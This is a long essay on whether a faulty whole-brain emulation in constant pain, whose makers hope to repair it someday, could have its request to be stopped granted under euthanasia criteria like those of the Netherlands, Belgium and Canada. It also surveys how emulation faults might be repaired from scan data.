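# Irremediable suffering in brain emulations that might later be repaired

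## Faulty emulations and the request to be stopped

A whole-brain emulation is a computer model that copies the structure of a particular brain closely enough to reproduce how that brain works. Nobody has yet made one of a human brain. Philosophers and neuroscientists discuss them because a model that worked like a human brain might also have feelings, and because the first attempts would probably go wrong. A faulty emulation could be in pain, say so, and ask its makers to stop it for good. Its makers could answer that they expect to repair it some day.

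Several euthanasia laws let doctors grant a patient's wish to die only if the suffering has no prospect of improvement and no reasonable alternative exists. That test is hard to apply to an emulation's request to be stopped, because somebody can nearly always say that a later version will fix the problem.

### How one would make an emulation

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) define emulation more strictly than simulation. A simulation only has to give the same outputs as the brain it imitates, while an emulation must produce them through the same internal processes, down to some chosen level of detail. Their example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. It can write in the diarist's voice, but if someone asks it about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make one up. An emulation would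 find the memory or report that there was none.

The distinction matters when the output is a complaint of pain. The diary model can write that it is in agony without having anything like a pain pathway. An emulation would make the same complaint because its copies of the pain pathways were active, which is roughly why a person would make it.

Researchers would first record as much of the living brain's activity as they could. They would then scan the brain, destroying it in the process. To do this, they would fix it chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software would trace each nerve fibre from slice to slice and rebuild the cells in three dimensions, and people would correct the result. The result would be a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which and at how many points.

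A brain map doesn't compute anything by itself, so modellers have to add equations for how each neuron gathers its inputs, when it fires, and how strongly each synapse (the contact point between two neurons) passes on a signal. Finally, they run the model and connect it to a virtual or robotic body so that it can sense and move.

Each running copy of an emulation is an instance, with its own experiences from the moment it starts. A snapshot is a stored record of an emulation's complete state at one moment, from which its makers can restart it. The source brain is the biological brain that was emulated.

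In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced an emulation of a whole fruit fly brain in a virtual body (The Decoder, *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*). But Mineault (2026) reviewed later fly demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to single synapses measures about one cubic millimetre, and according to a survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons have been fully checked. The Allen Institute, which had a scientist on that survey, estimates that a human emulation is a few decades away.

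### Why the first ones would be faulty

A fault here is an error in the scan, the model or the software that makes the emulation work differently from its source brain. Such errors can arise at many points.

Tracing is the most obvious source of error. An article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), describes typical mistakes, such as the software merging two neurons into one or losing a fibre halfway along. People can catch these mistakes, but slowly. According to Mineault, the first version of one fly connectome, with about 140,000 neurons, took 33 person-years of checking. At that rate, a human brain, with some 86 billion neurons, would need around 20 million person-years. Tracing software is getting much better, but the makers of a human emulation would still have to accept nearly all of its output unchecked.

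Even a perfect wiring map would lack most of the numbers an emulation needs. It gives the number of synapses between two cells, but not each synapse's strength or delay, or the electrical properties of the neurons on either side. Eon built on a fly brain model that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024, which fills these gaps in the simplest way available. Every neuron gets the same threshold and the same time constants, because nobody can measure them cell by cell. The strength of a connection is its synapse count times a single constant for the whole brain, which the modellers found by trial and error. Another program predicts from the microscope images which chemical each synapse releases.

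The fly model works better than might be expected. When the modellers activate the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spreads through the network to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, and a real fly also extends its proboscis when it tastes sugar. Experimenters then tested the model's predictions on living flies, and some held while others did not, according to Троицкий вариант — Наука. That is a respectable result for a fly model, but a human emulation of the same quality would be, at best, a person with brain damage.

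There are reasons to expect emulation to go worse for humans than for flies. Mineault notes that fly brains vary little between individuals and that their wiring largely determines how they function, whereas in the mammalian cortex much depends on what the animal has learned. Electron microscopy also shows very little of the brain's chemistry, such as which receptors are at a synapse. And current models mostly leave out neuromodulators, the substances that change how whole circuits respond. The body's own opioids act in this way, so an error in pain control is a plausible example, since it involves a part of the brain's workings that modellers know they are missing.

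The makers could only partly test for such errors before running an emulation. Researchers can record from single neurons in humans only in clinical settings and in tiny regions, and no method has yet captured more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once. Zanichelli and colleagues add that passive recordings often fail to determine a model's parameters, so a wrong model can match the data as well as the right one. They propose to learn the rules that lead from structure to function in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure nearly everything, and then apply those rules to larger brains. That should reduce the number of faults, but it would not show whether the rules hold for a particular person's pain. The first good evidence on that might come from the emulation's own complaints.

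The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2003 that the first conscious machines would have all kinds of deficits, would experience those deficits, and would have nobody to speak for them on any ethics committee. He concluded that nobody should build such machines. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reprints the passage.

### Sandberg's patients without a cure

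Anders Sandberg, an Oxford philosopher who had trained as a computational neuroscientist, asked what follows if somebody builds brain emulations anyway. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) surveys the field's moral problems, including damaged emulations. He told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that early scans might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations, which their makers would then have a duty to look after.

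In a passage quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, Sandberg argues that if it would be wrong to let a human in the same condition die, it is also wrong to shut down the emulation. Researchers who went through many flawed versions before making a good one could end up with many emulation "patients" who use up resources, teach the researchers nothing more, and lack "any realistic chance of a 'cure'". He was unsure whether it would be acceptable for the researchers to store them instead and try to build a better version.

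The argument rests on Sandberg's advice to err on the side of caution, because nobody knows whether an emulation would feel anything. He first worked out this advice for laboratory animals. As BioEdge reports it, people should assume an emulation has whatever mental life its original may have had, and treat it accordingly. One reason he gives, in his blog post *Ethics of brain emulations, New Scientist edition*, is that researchers find it convenient to think that a simulation cannot matter, since this saves work and conflict. He adds that once people have classed something this way, they have a motive to keep doing so.

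He allows for evidence on the other side. If the electrical activity inside an emulated animal looked nothing like the real animal's, he told Ars Technica in *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, the model would not be close enough to worry about. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure would also suggest that there was probably no consciousness, though he found that case closer to worrisome. So the worse an emulation's fault, the weaker the reason to think that anyone suffers from it, and a badly broken emulation might not be conscious at all. The hard cases are emulations in which almost everything works but the remaining fault causes pain.

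Sandberg's argument is also conditional, and it can support stopping an emulation. If the makers may not stop an emulation because doctors may not end the life of a matching human, then the makers may stop it where doctors may end the life of a patient who asks to die and whose suffering is beyond remedy. By that reasoning, the emulated patients he worried about, who have no realistic chance of a cure, would have the strongest claim to be stopped if they asked.

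It may be hard to establish that an emulation is beyond cure. A dying patient's body limits what medicine can still try, but an emulation's makers can keep its snapshot for as long as the storage lasts, and their tools may improve in that time. They may rarely be able to conclude that there is no realistic chance of a cure, and very often only that there is no cure yet.

The comparison with a human death is also loose because pulling the plug on an emulation can mean several different acts, unlike taking a patient off a ventilator. Sandberg pointed out to Live Science that people could stop an emulation, delete it or restore it from a backup, and that part of what makes death bad is that it is irreversible. Makers who halt an instance and keep its snapshot have only paused it. It experiences nothing, and they can start it again. An instance that asks to be stopped for good is also asking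 its makers never to restart it.

### An instance in pain

In a hypothetical case, a company has made an emulation of an adult and is running one instance of it. Its memory, speech and reasoning match what friends of the original person remember. In the original brain, one pathway damped incoming pain signals. The modellers made that pathway far too weak, so signals that the original person would hardly have noticed reach the instance at full force. Nothing is wrong with its virtual body, but it is in constant severe pain. It asks the company to stop running it and never start it again.

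The company accepts that the instance is in pain. Its engineers have a fair idea of which pathway is at fault and believe they can repair it, but they don't know when. They ask the instance to wait for a repair that might come next spring or in twenty years.

The engineers in this case have tried every way they know to switch off the pain, and so far it is still there. Effective pain relief may be possible. Sandberg told Ars Technica he expects that programmers could give emulations virtual painkillers much better than real ones, by leaving out the signals that correspond to pain.

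The most disputable assumption in this case is that the instance can suffer at all. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) summarises Eric Mandelbaum's argument that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular hardware, for instance on the way it passes information back and forth between electrical and chemical form. If he is right, a model at the level of whole neurons might complain of pain without feeling any, and its request would raise no question about suffering. Sandberg thinks researchers can't settle this by argument alone and will have to build a human emulation and ask it. The instance in this case has, in effect, already answered. Its answer isn't proof, but it counts for more than the same words from the diary model, because the instance has a working pain system with one setting wrong.

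The instance is also competent. It understands what is wrong with it, what the company offers and what stopping would mean, and it can weigh these against each other. Many real early emulations would fail this condition. In a 2013 talk reported by Gizmodo, Sandberg warned of emulations that have rights but also "existences not worth experiencing", or that cannot express their wishes. Someone else would have to decide for emulations that are not competent, as relatives and courts now do for patients who cannot speak. The case excludes them so that doubts about competence don't weaken the request.

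Finally, the request is settled. The instance has repeated it over a long period, nobody has pressed it to ask, and it has heard the company's best account of the repair. The period has to be long in subjective time, the time the emulation experiences, which depends on how fast the computer runs it. At a thousand times normal speed, an instance lives through a month in about 43 minutes. A manager who checked back after an hour might think the request hasty, though the instance would have had weeks to reconsider it.

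The instance cannot carry out its own decision to be stopped. Chomanski uses the political philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition of vulnerability, under which one party is vulnerable to another if it lacks something it needs to flourish and can get it only from the other, who is free to withhold it. Emulations are extremely vulnerable in this sense, because anyone with access to the computer can alter or erase them. The instance in pain is vulnerable to the company in two ways, since only the company can repair it or stop it. A human patient whose doctors refuse euthanasia can still turn down treatment, or stop eating and drinking. The instance has no comparable option unless the engineers build one.

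The company has to answer the request, and continuing to run the instance while deciding is in effect a temporary refusal. Does a real prospect of repair, with no known date, outweigh the request to be stopped? If the instance has to wait, who bears the suffering in the meantime?

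## What euthanasia laws count as irremediable suffering

Human patients already make much the same request under euthanasia laws in the Netherlands, Belgium and Canada, which use different words for the suffering that qualifies. The suffering must be irremediable in Canada, have no prospect of improvement in the Netherlands, and be impossible to alleviate in Belgium. Roughly, all three mean that no realistic option the patient could reasonably accept would end the suffering or make it bearable.

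None of these laws covers an emulation. They are exceptions to the criminal law on killing, written for human patients, and nobody has settled whether stopping an emulation would count as killing. But legislators, judges and review bodies have had to decide when the chance of improvement is high enough to refuse a patient's request for euthanasia, and a company looking for a standard for emulations could borrow theirs.

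### The Dutch test

Euthanasia is a crime in the Netherlands unless a doctor performs it, meets the six criteria in an Act that came into force in 2002, and reports the death. One of five regional committees checks each case afterwards, and the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' *Euthanasia Code 2022* (2022) explains how they interpret the criteria. A committee must follow the Code or explain why a case is exceptional enough to depart from it.

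Four of the criteria concern the request and the procedure. The doctor must be satisfied that the request is voluntary and well considered, inform the patient about the prognosis, consult an independent doctor who sees the patient, and carry out the procedure with due medical care. The other two concern remedies. The doctor must be satisfied that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor and patient must conclude together that there is no reasonable alternative.

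The patient does not have to be dying, so the lack of a natural lifespan would not in itself disqualify an emulation. Meeting the criteria does not give a patient a right to euthanasia. A Dutch doctor may still refuse, and the patient can then look for another doctor, but the instance in pain can ask only the company.

Under the Code, suffering has no prospect of improvement if the disease or disorder causing it is incurable and nothing, including pain relief, can ease the symptoms enough to make the suffering bearable. The doctor has to look for "realistic options" and weigh what each one could achieve against the burden it would place on the patient.

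The doctor is mainly responsible for judging whether there is no prospect of improvement, based on the diagnosis and prognosis. In *Unbearable suffering without prospect of improvement*, a short guide on their website, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees write that doctors can judge this "with a reasonable degree of objectivity". They regard unbearableness as subjective, since it depends on the patient's stamina, personality and circumstances. The doctor must still be able to feel, from the patient's point of view, that the suffering is unbearable, and must later convince the committee of it.

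The committees treat the search for a reasonable alternative as closely linked to the question of prospects. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees sum up their definition in three conditions. An alternative to euthanasia is reasonable if:

1. it significantly relieves the patient's unbearable suffering;
2. it has positive effects within a reasonable period of time;
3. its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

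An option that fails any of the three conditions is no reason to refuse the request. The option need not be a medical treatment. The committees give no figure for the reasonable period, but elsewhere in the Code they look for benefits "in the short term" and for relief that starts fairly quickly and lasts. A long or invasive treatment with limited results generally fails. Much depends on what the patient has already been through. The committees accept that sometimes "enough is enough", as someone worn out by earlier treatments may find another one too heavy a burden.

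The patient has a large say in whether an alternative is reasonable, because its benefits and drawbacks are judged from the patient's point of view. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees' web guide *No reasonable alternative* gives examples of reasons for refusing care. The side effects may outweigh the benefits, or the patient may be unwilling to go on losing dignity and independence. The doctor must explain in the report why the patient found the possible alternatives unreasonable or unacceptable.

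A competent patient may refuse any treatment. But if the treatment was a reasonable alternative, the Regional Euthanasia Review Committees warn that the doctor may be unable to grant the euthanasia request "at that moment". They are firmest about psychiatric patients, writing that one who refuses a reasonable alternative "cannot be said to be suffering with no prospect of improvement".

This rule goes back to the criminal case of Boudewijn Chabot, a psychiatrist who had helped a fifty-year-old woman to die. She had no physical illness, but she had lost both her sons and did not want treatment for her grief. In 1994 the Dutch Supreme Court accepted that suffering without a physical cause can qualify. It also held that, in principle, suffering has a prospect of improvement if the patient has freely refused a realistic alternative. The Court convicted Chabot because no independent expert had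 examined the woman, but it did not punish him.

The refusal rule and the patient's large say are compatible if the patient's reasons matter more than the refusal itself, even though a patient who refuses a treatment presumably thinks it unreasonable. Severe side effects, for example, can make a treatment unreasonable for a particular person. If a patient refuses without such a reason, the treatment is presumably still as reasonable as before, and the doctor has to refuse euthanasia.

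The committees expect doctors to be particularly cautious when a psychiatric patient is fairly young and might live for many more years. The doctor must consult an independent psychiatrist and explore carefully what else might help. A request from such a patient can still be granted. In 2016, the committees found that doctors had met all the criteria in the cases of a woman in her forties and a man in his thirties.

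### Belgium's single clause

Under the Belgian Act of 28 May 2002, an adult patient must be in "a medically futile condition of constant and unbearable physical or mental suffering", according to the English text in the Constitutional Court's *Judgment no. 153/2015* (2015). The suffering must be impossible to alleviate and result from a serious and incurable condition "caused by illness or accident". The official French text, FPS Public Health's *Loi du 28 mai 2002 relative à l'euthanasie* (2002), uses the word *inapaisable*, which means roughly that nothing can soothe it.

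The doctor must discuss with the patient the treatment and palliative care "still remaining", and together they must come to believe that there is no reasonable alternative. This is close to the Dutch procedure, but the Act does not list conditions that would make an alternative reasonable. A second doctor examines the patient and checks that the condition is incurable and that nobody can relieve the suffering. If the patient clearly will not die in the foreseeable future, a third doctor, either a psychiatrist or a specialist in the condition, must carry out the same examination and checks, and at least a month must pass between the written request and the euthanasia.

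These criteria are in Article 3 of the Act, which has no rule on refused treatment. One could derive a rule like the Dutch one from the words "no reasonable alternative", because a patient who turns down a good treatment still has a reasonable alternative. One could also read the article as leaving each refusal to the conversation between doctor and patient.

The words "illness or accident" would be difficult to apply to an emulation. A pain pathway that modellers made too weak is hardly an illness in the ordinary sense, though it might count as the result of an accident. The Dutch equivalent requires only that the suffering have a medical dimension. Neither phrase concerns whether anyone can relieve the pain, so it seems fair to treat a fault as a disease for this comparison.

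### Relief the patient finds acceptable

In February 2015, before Parliament acted, the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the ban on doctors helping competent patients to die in *Carter v. Canada*. *Interpreting Canada's Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID) Legislation*, from the Canadian think tank IRPP, quotes the Court's holding that "irremediable" does not require patients to undertake treatments they find unacceptable.

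Parliament then wrote a definition with three requirements, in section 241.2(2) of Canada's *Criminal Code*. The person must have a serious and incurable illness, disease or disability, be in "an advanced state of irreversible decline in capability", and have lasting suffering that is intolerable to them and "cannot be relieved under conditions that they consider acceptable".

The last phrase of the Canadian clause gives the patient more power than Dutch practice does, because the test is what the patient considers acceptable, however unusual their reasons. A Dutch patient has a large say in whether an alternative is reasonable, but doctor and patient have to agree, and a committee may review their conclusion.

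The other two requirements limit this power, because practitioners must be satisfied that the person meets them. Health Canada's *Model Practice Standard for Medical Assistance in Dying (MAID)* (2023), a model text for the bodies that regulate doctors and nurse practitioners, defines "incurable" as having no reasonable treatments left. The clinician and patient decide what is reasonable by considering the "recognized, available, and potentially effective treatments" in light of the person's health, beliefs, values and goals. The standard defines "irreversible" in nearly the same way, but refers to interventions instead of treatments. Both words therefore have a less final meaning than in ordinary speech.

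According to the Government of Canada's *Advice to the Profession*, patients do not have to try every possible treatment regardless of harm, or one that exists somewhere in the world but is out of their reach. But refusing all or most treatments does not automatically make a patient incurable. Assessors need grounds for believing that no reasonable treatment remains, and a patient who refuses nearly everything may leave them without such grounds. In the Netherlands, the reason is instead that a refused alternative shows there was still a prospect of improvement.

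People who are not near a natural death face extra safeguards. Canada's Criminal Code requires at least 90 clear days between the start of the first assessment and the procedure, unless the person is about to lose the capacity to consent. Two practitioners must discuss the "reasonable and available means" of relief with the person and agree that the person has seriously considered them. According to the Government of Canada, serious consideration includes genuine openness to those means.

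The requirement of decline could defeat the instance's request before anyone had discussed a repair. Health Canada defines capability as a person's functioning, their ability to do things that are meaningful to them, as distinct from their symptoms, so a person can have incurable symptoms without being in decline. The instance thinks, remembers and speaks much as the original person did, so it would have to show that constant pain severely limits what it can do with those abilities. It would also have to show a decline, which would be difficult because it has had the fault since it started running. One could compare it with the source brain instead, but the Canadian texts contain no guidance on that.

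As of late November 2026, Canada's Criminal Code bars assisted death for people whose only condition is a mental illness, but that exclusion is due to end on 17 March 2027. The Canadian Press' *Liberal MAID committee chair wants separate votes for mental illness, diseases* (2026) reports that MPs voted 225 to 89 to send Bill C-41 to committee. The bill would keep the exclusion and allow people to request an assisted death in advance. As reported, neither change would redefine "irremediable".

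CityNews' *A stab in the back* (2026) reports that Justice Minister Sean Fraser justified keeping the exclusion by pointing to a lack of medical consensus on whether mental illnesses are irremediable, and clinicians do disagree about how well anyone can judge that. The government excludes the whole group, while Dutch doctors, who face the same doubts, decide case by case with extra caution. The makers of the first human emulations might know even less about an emulation's prospects than psychiatrists know about those of a patient with long-standing depression. On the Canadian approach, that ignorance would be a reason to refuse euthanasia to every such emulation, including any that nobody would ever manage to repair.

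| | Netherlands | Belgium | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose judgment counts | The doctor's on prospects; doctor's and patient's together on alternatives, with a large say for the patient | The doctors' on the suffering and the condition; doctor's and patient's together on alternatives | Two practitioners' on eligibility; the patient's on which relief is acceptable |
| How soon relief must come | Within a "reasonable period of time" | No period in the Act | Within a "reasonable timeframe", which practitioner and patient work out |
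| Shortest wait before the procedure | None fixed | One month if death is not near | Usually 90 days if death is not reasonably foreseeable |
| What refusing treatment does | Can block the request if the treatment was a reasonable alternative | No rule in article 3 | Refusing unacceptable relief is no bar; refusing all or most treatment does not make a condition incurable |

### Treatments that do not exist yet

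Researchers are working on treatments for most serious diseases, and some of today's incurable diseases will have a cure in fifty years. If "incurable" meant that nobody would ever find a cure, no doctor could honestly certify it and none of the three laws could work. So "incurable" has to refer to what medicine can do now or fairly soon.

The Canadian guidance comes closest to saying so outright. A treatment that nobody has developed is neither "recognized" nor "available", so it doesn't stop a condition from being incurable in Health Canada's sense. If a patient can get an "established and effective intervention" within a reasonable time, the Government of Canada advises the assessor to tell them that they are not eligible for now. How long is reasonable depends partly on how long the patient can wait. This advice fits waiting lists for treatments that other patients are already receiving.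 A repair to an emulation that no engineer has ever carried out would not be established, however promising it looked.

This reading is weakened by its reliance on wording from guidance. The statute itself contains only "incurable", "irreversible" and "cannot be relieved". William Pentney, then Canada's deputy justice minister, told MPs in testimony on openparliament.ca that "irremediable" was meant to separate lasting conditions from transient ones. A company could argue that a fault with a repair on the way is transient. The argument would be fairly good if the engineers had a working repair and a date for it. If they had neither, the same argument would make any condition that somebody hopes to cure count as transient.

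Another witness, Angus Gunn, expected the list of irremediable conditions to change as medicine advanced. He told a parliamentary committee, in testimony also on openparliament.ca, that a definition fixed in statute would come to cover both too many people and too few, and he wanted to leave the judgment to doctors. Parliament wrote a definition anyway. If he was right that the list changes, a condition can be irremediable one year and treatable ten years later without anyone having made a mistake, and a later repair would not prove that the company was wrong to grant the instance's request.

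The Belgian Act probably judges a conscious patient's condition by the treatments known now. Article 4, on written directives from patients who have since lost consciousness, requires a condition that is irreversible "given the current state of medical science". Article 3, as Belgium's Constitutional Court reproduces it, has no such phrase, so it could be read as requiring that even future medicine could not cure a conscious patient. But the doctor's duties suggest a present standard. Doctors have to "ascertain" that nobody can alleviate the suffering, which they can do only with the treatments they know, and they discuss with the patient the options "still remaining".

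Dutch practice leaves more room to consider future treatments. The Regional Euthanasia Review Committees refer to "realistic" options and never require that a treatment be established. If a new drug had done well in trials and was due in hospitals in two months, a Dutch doctor could reasonably ask many patients to wait for it. A drug that was still only a laboratory idea would be hard to call realistic. The Code gives no example of either case and no rule for how likely a treatment must be to become available, or to work once available.

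The Code makes the patient's life expectancy relevant to whether an alternative is reasonable. A treatment that takes four months to work is useless to a patient with three weeks to live, but someone with forty years ahead might well accept the delay. An emulation has no natural lifespan, so if this factor were applied mechanically, almost any wait would seem reasonable as a small part of the life it might have. But the committees also expect an alternative to bring benefits in the short term, and they make no exception for the young. A long life expectancy can therefore probably lengthen the reasonable period somewhat, but hardly to decades.

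All of these rules were written for patients who experience time at the same rate as their doctors, which may not be true of an emulation. A six-month wait would last five subjective years for an emulation running at ten times normal speed, and about 18 days for one running at a tenth of normal speed. The texts use calendar time because there was never a reason to measure waits differently for human patients. Since the second Dutch condition is meant to limit how long a patient suffers, subjective time seems the better measure, but using it would extend the rule, and nobody has had to do that.

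Judging a request by whether treatment is "available" also presupposes that the person judging it does not control the treatment. A family doctor can't decide when a new drug will be ready, but the company can put more engineers on the repair or move them to another project, and then present the distant date as a fact about the case. The closest case in the Canadian advice is a patient who meets the criteria but whose suffering could be relieved if not for barriers in the health system. The Government of Canada describes this as a dilemma for the practitioner, who should inform the patient about every available option and remove whatever barriers they can. It does not treat the missing help as a ground for refusal.

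It could also be hard to find someone both qualified and independent to judge whether a repair was realistic. Dutch doctors who lack the expertise to judge an alternative must involve someone who has it, and the independent doctor must have no financial tie to the one who performs the euthanasia. For a new fault in a new kind of emulation, perhaps only the company's own engineers would have the expertise.

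Finally, it isn't clear that a patient can refuse a treatment that does not exist. The Chabot rule covers a patient who freely turns down a realistic alternative, usually a treatment that a doctor could start if the patient agreed. Nobody can offer the instance a repair now, so it is only refusing to wait for one. The company could reply that waiting is itself the alternative, since alternatives need not be medical, but waiting alone relieves nothing. Whether the refusal rule applies therefore depends on whether the expected repair is realistic and near enough to count as an alternative.

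### The three conditions and the instance in pain

The first Dutch condition is that the alternative must significantly relieve the suffering. If the engineers are right about which pathway is at fault, correcting it would return the pain signals to the strength the original person felt, and the constant pain should stop. The repair they describe would therefore easily meet this condition. But the Code is about a proposed treatment, and the engineers don't have one yet; everything they have tried has failed.

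The second condition, a reasonable period, is harder to apply because the company's estimate ranges from next spring to twenty years. A wait of a few months might be reasonable, at least if the instance runs at normal speed, but twenty years would not be short-term relief for anyone. The instance can argue that an alternative without a date can't satisfy a condition about time. The company can answer that the period has to be reasonable, not guaranteed. It can add that a refusal need only hold for now, because the instance can ask again next year if there has been no progress. Dutch doctors sometimes have to refuse a request for the moment too, but they usually know more about how long the alternative would take.

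The third condition requires the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, so the first question is whether the pain of waiting counts as a drawback. The committees' examples of what adds to a burden include side effects, earlier treatments and the patient's stamina. Months or years of severe pain seem to belong with these, and the instance, whose own view carries a lot of weight, has already said that it would rather stop. On a narrower view, the wait belongs under the second condition, and only the burden of the repair itself counts under the third. That burden could be close to nothing if the engineers can correct one setting and leave the rest of the instance alone, or very large if they have to restart it from an earlier snapshot and it loses everything that has happened since. The engineers have told the instance which pathway they want to repair, but not how.

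## Which faults can be repaired, and how

A repair here means any change that removes a fault or its harmful effect. There are four kinds, and how burdensome each would be depends on what the engineers have to do.

| Repair | What the engineers do | What the emulation keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch in place | Correct the fault in the instance | All its memories, including those of the pain | Only the faulty settings |
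| Rollback | Restart from an earlier snapshot with the fault corrected | Everything up to the snapshot | Everything the instance has experienced since |
| Re-scan | Build a new emulation from better data on the same source brain | The memories of the source brain | Everything the instance has experienced |
| Fill-in | Replace missing data with values typical of other brains | Everything the scan did capture | The person's own version of the missing part |

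A fill-in only determines where the new data come from, so engineers would combine it with a patch or a restart. Whether a restarted or rebuilt emulation is the same being who suffered is a separate problem.

Three questions decide which repair can work:

1. Is the missing information already in the stored scan data?
2. If not, does the source brain or its tissue survive?
3. Can the engineers make the correction in the running instance, or only by a restart?

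### What survives the scan

Preparing a brain for scanning kills it, so the makers of an emulation could not go back to the living brain. A re-scan would mean taking new images of preserved tissue, and whether any is left depends largely on which microscope they used for the first scan.

Two common imaging methods destroy the tissue as they image it. In focused ion beam scanning electron microscopy (FIB-SEM), the microscope photographs the surface of a block of tissue, an ion beam mills away a layer 5 to 20 nanometres thick, and the process repeats. Serial block-face microscopy uses a diamond knife instead, and the operators discard the slices. Hayworth (2018), in *Vitrifying the Connectomic Self*, imagines a human brain going through a version of the milling process. Vacuum pumps remove the brain's atoms, leaving only the images on hard drives.

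Other methods keep the slices. In serial-section transmission electron microscopy, technicians cut the sections first, collect them on grids or tape, and send the electron beam through each one. In array tomography, they place the sections on tape or silicon wafers, and Zanichelli and colleagues note that a laboratory can later stain these again and re-image any region. X-ray microscopy generally leaves the whole sample intact, although high doses damage it. This method is much less developed, and researchers have resolved single synapses with it only under special laboratory conditions.

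Keeping the slices for a re-scan rules out FIB-SEM. *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, which maps about half of the fly's central brain, reports that FIB-SEM images had few artefacts and that this made tracing much faster. A company that wanted as few tracing errors as possible might well choose FIB-SEM and give up the option of a re-scan.

A project that preserves a brain emulation for later repair would have to decide how much data to keep. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of one human brain at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes. They put the world's entire digital storage in 2025 at about 16 zettabytes. Compression could shrink the images 128-fold without harming later tracing, but that would still leave roughly 20 million terabytes. A record of the wiring alone takes up far less space. One map of half a fly's brain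 was made from about 26 terabytes of images, and its connections fit into 26 megabytes.

A company could save a lot of money by keeping only the wiring map of a brain and deleting the images, but its engineers could then never check doubtful connections against them. Zanichelli and colleagues think early projects will probably have to keep detailed images, because nobody yet knows which biological details matter.

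### Software errors

A software error is the easiest fault to repair, at least in principle. Suppose a programmer has put a wrong sign into the code for one type of synapse. The scan and everything the modellers derived from it are still correct, so no information about the source brain is missing. The engineers can patch the instance in place by pausing it, correcting the code and resuming from the same state.

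Correcting the code may not end the pain, because the error may have changed the instance while it was running. Zanichelli and colleagues would call a model even a minimal emulation only if its connections could change, grow and disappear as a brain's do. Such an instance would learn from its own faulty signals. If it had been in pain for a year before the code was corrected, that year would have shaped its network, and some of the pain might remain.

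The engineers could try to find and reverse these changes, or restore a snapshot taken before they built up. If the error was there from the start, only the first snapshot is free of its effects, and restoring it would erase the instance's whole life so far.

### Wrongly traced connections

Engineers can also use stored images to correct the wiring. Human experts fix wrongly split or merged neurons in a program that shows the microscope images alongside the traced shapes, which they can rotate, join and cut. *ConnectomeBench* (2025) tests whether language models can do the same work.

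Small errors in aligning the images are a major cause of tracing mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues report that software has in some cases cut real misalignments to 0.06 percent of neighbouring image pairs. If each image covers 20 nanometres of depth, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 images and would still cross about 30 misalignments at that rate.

The best example of a repair from old data is the fly connectome that took 33 person-years to check. Another group had photographed the brain and released the images in 2018, so Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) did not need the fly's tissue again. In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, they describe how they realigned those images, traced all the neurons automatically and opened the result to laboratories and volunteers for correction.

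To test their map, Dorkenwald and colleagues had proofreaders recheck 826 neurons. Measured by volume, the existing map scored 99.2 percent against the rechecked version. The map is less complete than this score suggests, because it attaches 93.7 percent of the sending sides of synapses to a checked neuron but only 44.7 percent of the receiving sides. Most receiving sides are on thin twigs, to which proofreaders had given less attention. The team keeps the map open for corrections and plans further versions. A company could maintain an emulation's wiring in the same way and treat each new version as a possible patch.

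The labour needed per neuron has fallen greatly in flies. Tracing one by hand took 11.2 hours on average in the 2018 project. The half-brain map needed over 50 person-years for about 25,000 neurons, and proofreading the later whole-brain map took about 19 minutes per neuron. Mammals are harder. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that checking just the nearby axon branches of one mouse cortical neuron takes 40 hours, or about $400 in wages.

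A company could first proofread the neurons involved in the complaint, as the fly laboratories did with the neurons they were studying. If a human pain pathway had 10,000 neurons and each took as long as the mouse neuron, proofreading the pathway would take about 200 person-years and cost $4 million, far less than proofreading a whole human brain.

Software is also taking over more of the proofreading. *Autoproof* (2025) presents a program that learns from people's corrections, and Zanichelli and colleagues mention another program, PATHFINDER, which reportedly speeds up proofreading 84-fold on high-quality images. Brown, Farkas and colleagues (2026) write in *ConnectomeBench2* that proofreading is still the rate-limiting step. They have released over 716,000 expert decisions on mouse, human, zebrafish and fly brains and trained a correction model on them.

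Once engineers have found the right connection, they still have to work out how to install it. The images show the brain as it was when the fixative reached it, but the instance has been learning ever since. Engineers would be attaching a missing branch to neurons that had adjusted to its absence over years. An instance might cope with a few such changes. If there were thousands, it could be safer to restart from the corrected map and lose everything the instance had lived through.

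### Badly fitted parameters

The instance in pain is faulty because the modellers made one pathway far too weak. They can recover the right strength only if it left a trace visible in the brain images. Hayworth cites a large body of research linking synapse size to synapse strength. If the modellers used a poor rule for inferring strength from size, they can apply a better one to the same images once somebody finds it.

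Old images may also contain information that no one can yet extract. Zanichelli and colleagues describe LICONN, a method whose developers imaged mouse brain tissue with labels on certain synaptic proteins. They then trained a network to predict the positions of those proteins from the structural images alone, and its predictions were accurate on images not used in training. The work covered only a handful of proteins in small samples, so it only hints at what might be possible for a human pain pathway.

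Some parameters may leave no such trace, and recordings from the living brain often fit several settings equally well. Researchers can sometimes tell these settings apart by stimulating or silencing neurons and seeing what changes. They can't do this to a brain that has been sliced, and doing it to the emulation would only show them how the emulation works, not how the source brain worked.

Hayworth suggests a way round this in a short story within his paper. Specialists adjust a man's emulation while he is awake, until roses have the colour he remembers and a pinprick hurts as much as it used to. In a footnote, Hayworth argues that a person's memories provide many overlapping checks of this sort. This would be a patch in place, and it is attractive for pain because the engineers could keep adjusting until the instance told them the pain was back to normal, without needing to know the original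 setting.

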